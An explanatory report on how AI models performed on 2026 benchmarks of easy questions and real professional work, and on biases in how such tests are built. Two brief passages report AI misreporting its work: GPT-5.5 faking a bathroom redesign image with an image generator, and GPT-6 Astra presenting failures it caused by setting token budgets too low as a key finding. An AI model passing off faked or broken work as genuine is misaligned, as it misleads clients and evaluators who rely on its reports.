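Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts about AI models' elementary mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kind. They included a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failure by a leading model would seem absurd. Because this excluded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, the results can't show how often models fail easy questions in general.

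Even on these questions, the five best models were nearly always right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

Much of that fall is arithmetic. Someone who is right 97% of the time and slips at random gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People also lose count and misread signs, so a claim that people are more reliable needs a human score under the same rule, not just evidence that most people can do the tasks.

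Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Guo and colleagues also traced over half of their models' failures to perception. Together, the two tests are good evidence that leading models in late 2026 were weaker at seeing than at reasoning.

### Tests of real work

Other new tests use work that people are normally paid to do. One is GDPval, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached this standard on about 71% of them. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained,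 so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

AI has done much worse on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 domains, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decide whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch in October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

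Some of that rise may have come from a better setup. In the July tests, a second AI agent criticised each draft and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because it costs more to run.

A human would score about 50% on this scale, not 100%, so Fable 5's 15.8% is still far below the human figure. If each client had hired a second, equally good freelancer and there were no ties, judges would have preferred the second freelancer's version about half the time.

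The result also depended on having human judges. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge on older models, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that came with it. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, AI judges from three companies agreed with one another on over 95% of answers, but they were comparing short answers with reference answers, which is much easier than inspecting an architect's files.

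Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

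Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gave both models and four others work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

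Epoch's test has its own bias, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average down. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The effect is still small, since adding one task at 100% to eleven that average 65% would raise the average only to about 68%. But if Epoch kept dropping mastered tasks, models could take over most of its work while their average score barely changed.

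Results also depend on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase tests AI systems on long projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. An assistant that meets most criteria can save its user a lot of time but can't replace the user.

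### Whether benchmark leaders also lead at work

Models that lead on ordinary benchmarks also tend to do well on work tasks, though not always in the same order. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two tied on Epoch's work tasks. Lee suggests in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this may be because Fable 5.1 scored higher on software while Astra scored higher on mathematics.

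GPT-6.2 Astra also leads on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks that the analyst firm SemiAnalysis published in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say the model is nevertheless bad at software engineering. They criticise GDPval for choosing its domains by their share of the economy, and instead chose areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That suits someone tracking the frontier of AI, but they deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, so GDPx is a poor sample of human work.

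Benchmark ranks therefore help somewhat in choosing between models, but much less in judging whether a model can do the job. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup in the same month that it failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees.

### What the record shows about untested domains

People don't always do better than AI on new tests. On TasteVal, which measures skill at choosing experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the human experts from the start. But researchers have good reasons to look for AI's weaknesses, and some now pay people to find them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam launched with a contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

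Because researchers went looking for AI failures, such tests provide little evidence of how often humans outperform AI. Even if humans led in all eight new tests, AI could still lead in 90 out of 100 untested domains, or in only 40.

How quickly AI catches up is also a biased measure. Once a test is public, companies can collect similar examples and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even careful sets of puzzles became vulnerable to this as training data expanded to target them, and Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student to the SAT, an American college admissions test. Companies can't train a model to a test that doesn't exist, so people may keep their leads in untested domains for longer than they did on the ARC tests.

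The results on Humanity's Sixth Sense show that training on published tests doesn't explain all of the progress. Robot control may be another example. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now rank first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On five benchmarks, the best system could reliably do 43% of the tasks (in at least four out of five tries), up from 25% three months earlier. But Playground sells evaluations, its index compares robots with each other rather than with people, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

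Some weaknesses could affect many untested domains at once. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they do. If that is still true, AI systems will probably struggle in jobs that people learn over months, such as running a restaurant, even if no one has tested them there. A good score at another strategy game wouldn't change this. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months, but that improvement came from successive models rather than from one model practicing.

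People probably still led in late 2026 at work that requires judging physical space, reading a social situation or learning on the job, even where nobody had tested it. The case for a human lead is much weaker for short written tasks with clear answers, because models already do well on so many of them. Researchers could check both forecasts more easily if they chose domains before knowing how AI performs in them, kept the questions private, and gave the same questions to each new generation of models.
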